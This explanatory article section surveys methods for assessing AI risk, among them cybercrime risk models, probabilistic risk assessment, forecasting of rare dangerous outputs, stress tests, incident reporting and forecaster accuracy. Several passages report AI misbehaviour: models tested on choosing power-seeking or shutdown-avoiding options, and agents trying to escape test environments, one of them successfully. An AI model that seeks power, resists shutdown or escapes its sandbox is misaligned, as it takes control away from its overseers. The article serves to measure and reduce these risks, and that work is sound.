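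Even the figures without AI depend on a lot of guesswork. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminals or groups that use other people's ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of ten, that 40% of the gangs attacked small firms, that 40% of those both locked and stole files, and that 29% of the remainder got in through a software weakness. That left about ten gangs. They settled on 200 attempts per year after one calculation gave 150 and another gave 350.

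The researchers measured AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software weaknesses. No data link scores on either benchmark to the number of successful crimes, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. These experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms, discussed their differences and then estimated again.

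This required each expert to make up to 50 estimates per round, too many to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, where the best scores at the time were about 55% and 12.5%. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. Much stronger models have appeared since October 2025, so the estimates for the hypothetical model may now be more relevant.

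In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by a state, expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled hackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used in the estimates without AI, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect on the attacks. In the worked example, removing all uncertainty around the best guesses would cut the average from $44 million to $20 million. The lower expected damage in these two scenarios is therefore weak evidence that AI makes the attacks less damaging.

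For ransomware attacks on small firms, the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower, and they expected a much smaller increase in total damage. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The human estimates are not a reliable standard either, since one expert gave a figure only a third of the value without AI, apparently by overlooking that value.

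The models leave out improvements in defence, AI companies' safeguards, entirely new kinds of attack and non-financial harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparisons.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long used a similar method, probabilistic risk assessment, to study accidents too rare for past cases to show how likely they are. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, using event trees to work forward from a first failure and fault trees to work backward from the damage to its possible causes.

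Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails 2% of the time, and operators fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or once in 500,000 years.

If there is also a 0.2% chance that a flood disables both generators, the risk is six times as high. Floodwater disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

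Nobody can check an estimate like once in 500,000 years by waiting, but an accident can show whether the engineers recognized the right dangers. Reviewers found that the best-known early assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the American regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. But the accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved the kind of small coolant leak that the study had identified as an important danger.

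*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has included in the analysis.

One method starts by listing a system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, assessors ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They then write out the chain of events from the system to the harm, rate its severity from 1 to 6 and assign it a likelihood band.

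The chains can include the ways harm becomes systemic. In one example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses, which do more damage as the system is used on more patients. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice comes to depend on them. A test of the first system would capture only the start of this chain.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, which suits an assessor who has to decide where to look first. Under their method, assessors who disagree discuss their reasons but choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against complacency, but it could distort a ranking by moving a risk up the list merely because people disagree about it. In their 2025 paper, Wisakanto and colleagues describe the accompanying spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing, so it is too soon to know whether two teams would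 rank the same risks alike.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

If a model passes every question in a test, the result gives only an upper limit on its failure rate, which the 3/*n* rule estimates. Researchers can learn more from the same questions by measuring how likely each one is to get a dangerous answer, because a question the model refuses once might still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them from Anthropic, did this for a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They then used the ten riskiest questions to forecast how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

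The forecast relies on a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous answer to the riskiest of *n* questions, then roughly

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the test. Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 100 questions and 10⁻³ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and should shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast for *p* is then 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, for 10,000 questions, 2% for 100,000 and 5% for a million.

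One test of this method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict results for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of tests, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest question were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

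The forecasting method also worked for behaviour that no attacker had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave a model many different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do with real tools.

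The total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because finding every possible dangerous answer takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of harmful answers with less computation. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then corrects for how much more often the copy gives them. For example, if the copy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give one, the original's rate is one in a million.

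This makes the measurements easier, but assessors still need to know what people will ask. Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, all of the same kind. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

### Simulations and stress tests

Financial supervisors often ask what would happen in a crisis without estimating how likely it is. In a stress test, they describe a severe recession and calculate which banks would run short of capital. The same approach works for organisations that share an AI model.

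Suppose ten hospitals each receive 80 emergency patients a day. Each can treat 100 with an AI model that sorts patients by urgency, but only 60 without it. If five hospitals lose the model, they have to send away 100 patients in total, and the other five can take exactly 100 more. If a sixth loses it, 120 patients need a place elsewhere but only 80 places are free, so 40 go untreated. If all ten lose it, 200 go untreated. A regulator who tested one hospital at a time would not discover that the network fails when a sixth hospital loses the model.

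That calculation sets in advance what each hospital does, but a simulation with AI agents can also show behaviour that nobody specified. Ross and colleagues in effect ran a stress test of this kind in their market experiment, where shared misleading commentary greatly increased AI traders' pricing errors. The experiment does not show how often real traders would receive such commentary or how human traders would react.

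A simulation is more convincing if it can reproduce a past event. For instance, a model of hospitals that depend on shared software should roughly match the delays caused by the CrowdStrike outage before anyone uses it to predict the effects of an AI failure.

### Incidents and near misses

The aviation industry learns from near misses as well as accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

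The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names and warns others about dangers. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

AI companies have near misses, such as when an agent tries to leave a test environment and fails. Other companies would benefit from knowing about these attempts before one of their own agents succeeds, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. But the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice apply to serious incidents, so many failed attempts may go unreported.

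Counts of reports can also mislead, because they can fall while harm rises. Suppose nurses catch 99% of a triage model's errors and report 2,000 of them a year, while another 20 or so reach patients. If the nurses come to trust the model and catch only 95%, they will report about 1,920 errors, 4% fewer than before, and about 100 will reach patients, five times as many.

Assessors can sometimes estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing two lists. If a regulator knows of 60 incidents, journalists know of 40, and 12 are on both lists, then the journalists found a fifth of the regulator's incidents. If they also found a fifth of all incidents, the total is 200, of which 112 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because journalists and regulators both tend to notice dramatic incidents, and both would miss a case in which a model misjudged a rejected job applicant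 and she never found out.

An assessor also needs to know how much people use each system to calculate its incident rate, just as airlines can divide incidents by flights. If a model's incidents double while its use triples, the model has become safer per use even though total harm has grown.

### How accurate forecasters have been

When there is little data, assessors ask experts for their estimates. The accuracy of these experts can be tested only on questions that already have an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers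 by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated some of AI's progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

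Forecasts of what people will do with AI can be too high, as the experts' forecasts for the biology trial were, so an assessor cannot correct expert forecasts simply by raising them all.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answers some of the same questions repeatedly. Assessors can check the panel's forecasts of near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete fairly soon, but not its forecasts of AI's overall effect on society, which matter more for assessing systemic risk.

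AI models now make forecasts too, and their accuracy bears on SaferAI's use of simulated experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, though the margins of error were wide. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* still put professional forecasters ahead of AI in spring 2026.

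*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters also scored higher than AI in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one of them the gap could have been due to chance. It argues that studies testing AI on past events may be unreliable, because the answers may have leaked into the information the model uses.

Even real parity on the Metaculus questions would be only weak evidence that SaferAI's models are accurate. Those questions were about topics such as the price of petrol in April 2026, where forecasters have years of data and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has a comparable record for predicting how many ransomware gangs a new model will create.

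### The charge of false precision

Impact estimates are easier to check when they are given as numbers rather than words. An assessor who rates ransomware "high" has assumed something about how many gangs there are and how often they succeed, but nobody else can see or challenge those assumptions. Two experts might both choose "high" while disagreeing a hundredfold about the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Publishing a single figure, such as $44 million, can still make guesses look more reliable than they are, particularly once someone copies the average into a summary and leaves out the range.

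Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. When evidence is weak, these bands convey the uncertainty more accurately, as long as each has a numerical definition.

Both replies show that numbers are easier to examine, but they can still be inaccurate. An assessor needs to know whether the ranking is reliable despite the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose two unrelated crimes had the two ranges in the ransomware example, with middle estimates of $12 million and $45 million. The second estimate is nearly four times the first, but the second crime would be more damaging only about 71% of the time. That is enough to decide which to examine first if the examinations cost the same, but it is a poor reason to ignore the other crime.

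The methods also estimate different quantities, so an assessor could use one method's results in another. For example, extrapolation can estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers, and a risk model can combine that rate with the number of people likely to misuse those answers.

| Method | What it needs | What it can rank | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A range for every step, from data or experts | Known kinds of attack, and the steps most worth studying | Attacks nobody has thought of, and defences left out of the model |
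| Probabilistic risk assessment | A broad list of hazards, chains of events and bands of likelihood | Many different risks from one system, roughly | Chains that assessors fail to imagine |
| Extrapolation of rare behaviour | Failure probabilities for a representative sample of questions | Models, by how often they would give a particular dangerous answer | New kinds of question, and what people do with the answers |
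| Simulation or stress test | A chosen crisis and realistic rules or agents | Weak points in a network, and safeguards against them | How likely the crisis is, and reactions the simulation leaves out |
| Incident and near-miss reports | People willing to report, and figures for use | Faults that already cause trouble | Errors nobody notices, and disasters without warning signs |
| Expert forecasts | Clear questions, and forecasters with a tested record | Risks that nobody can yet measure | Mistakes that most experts share |
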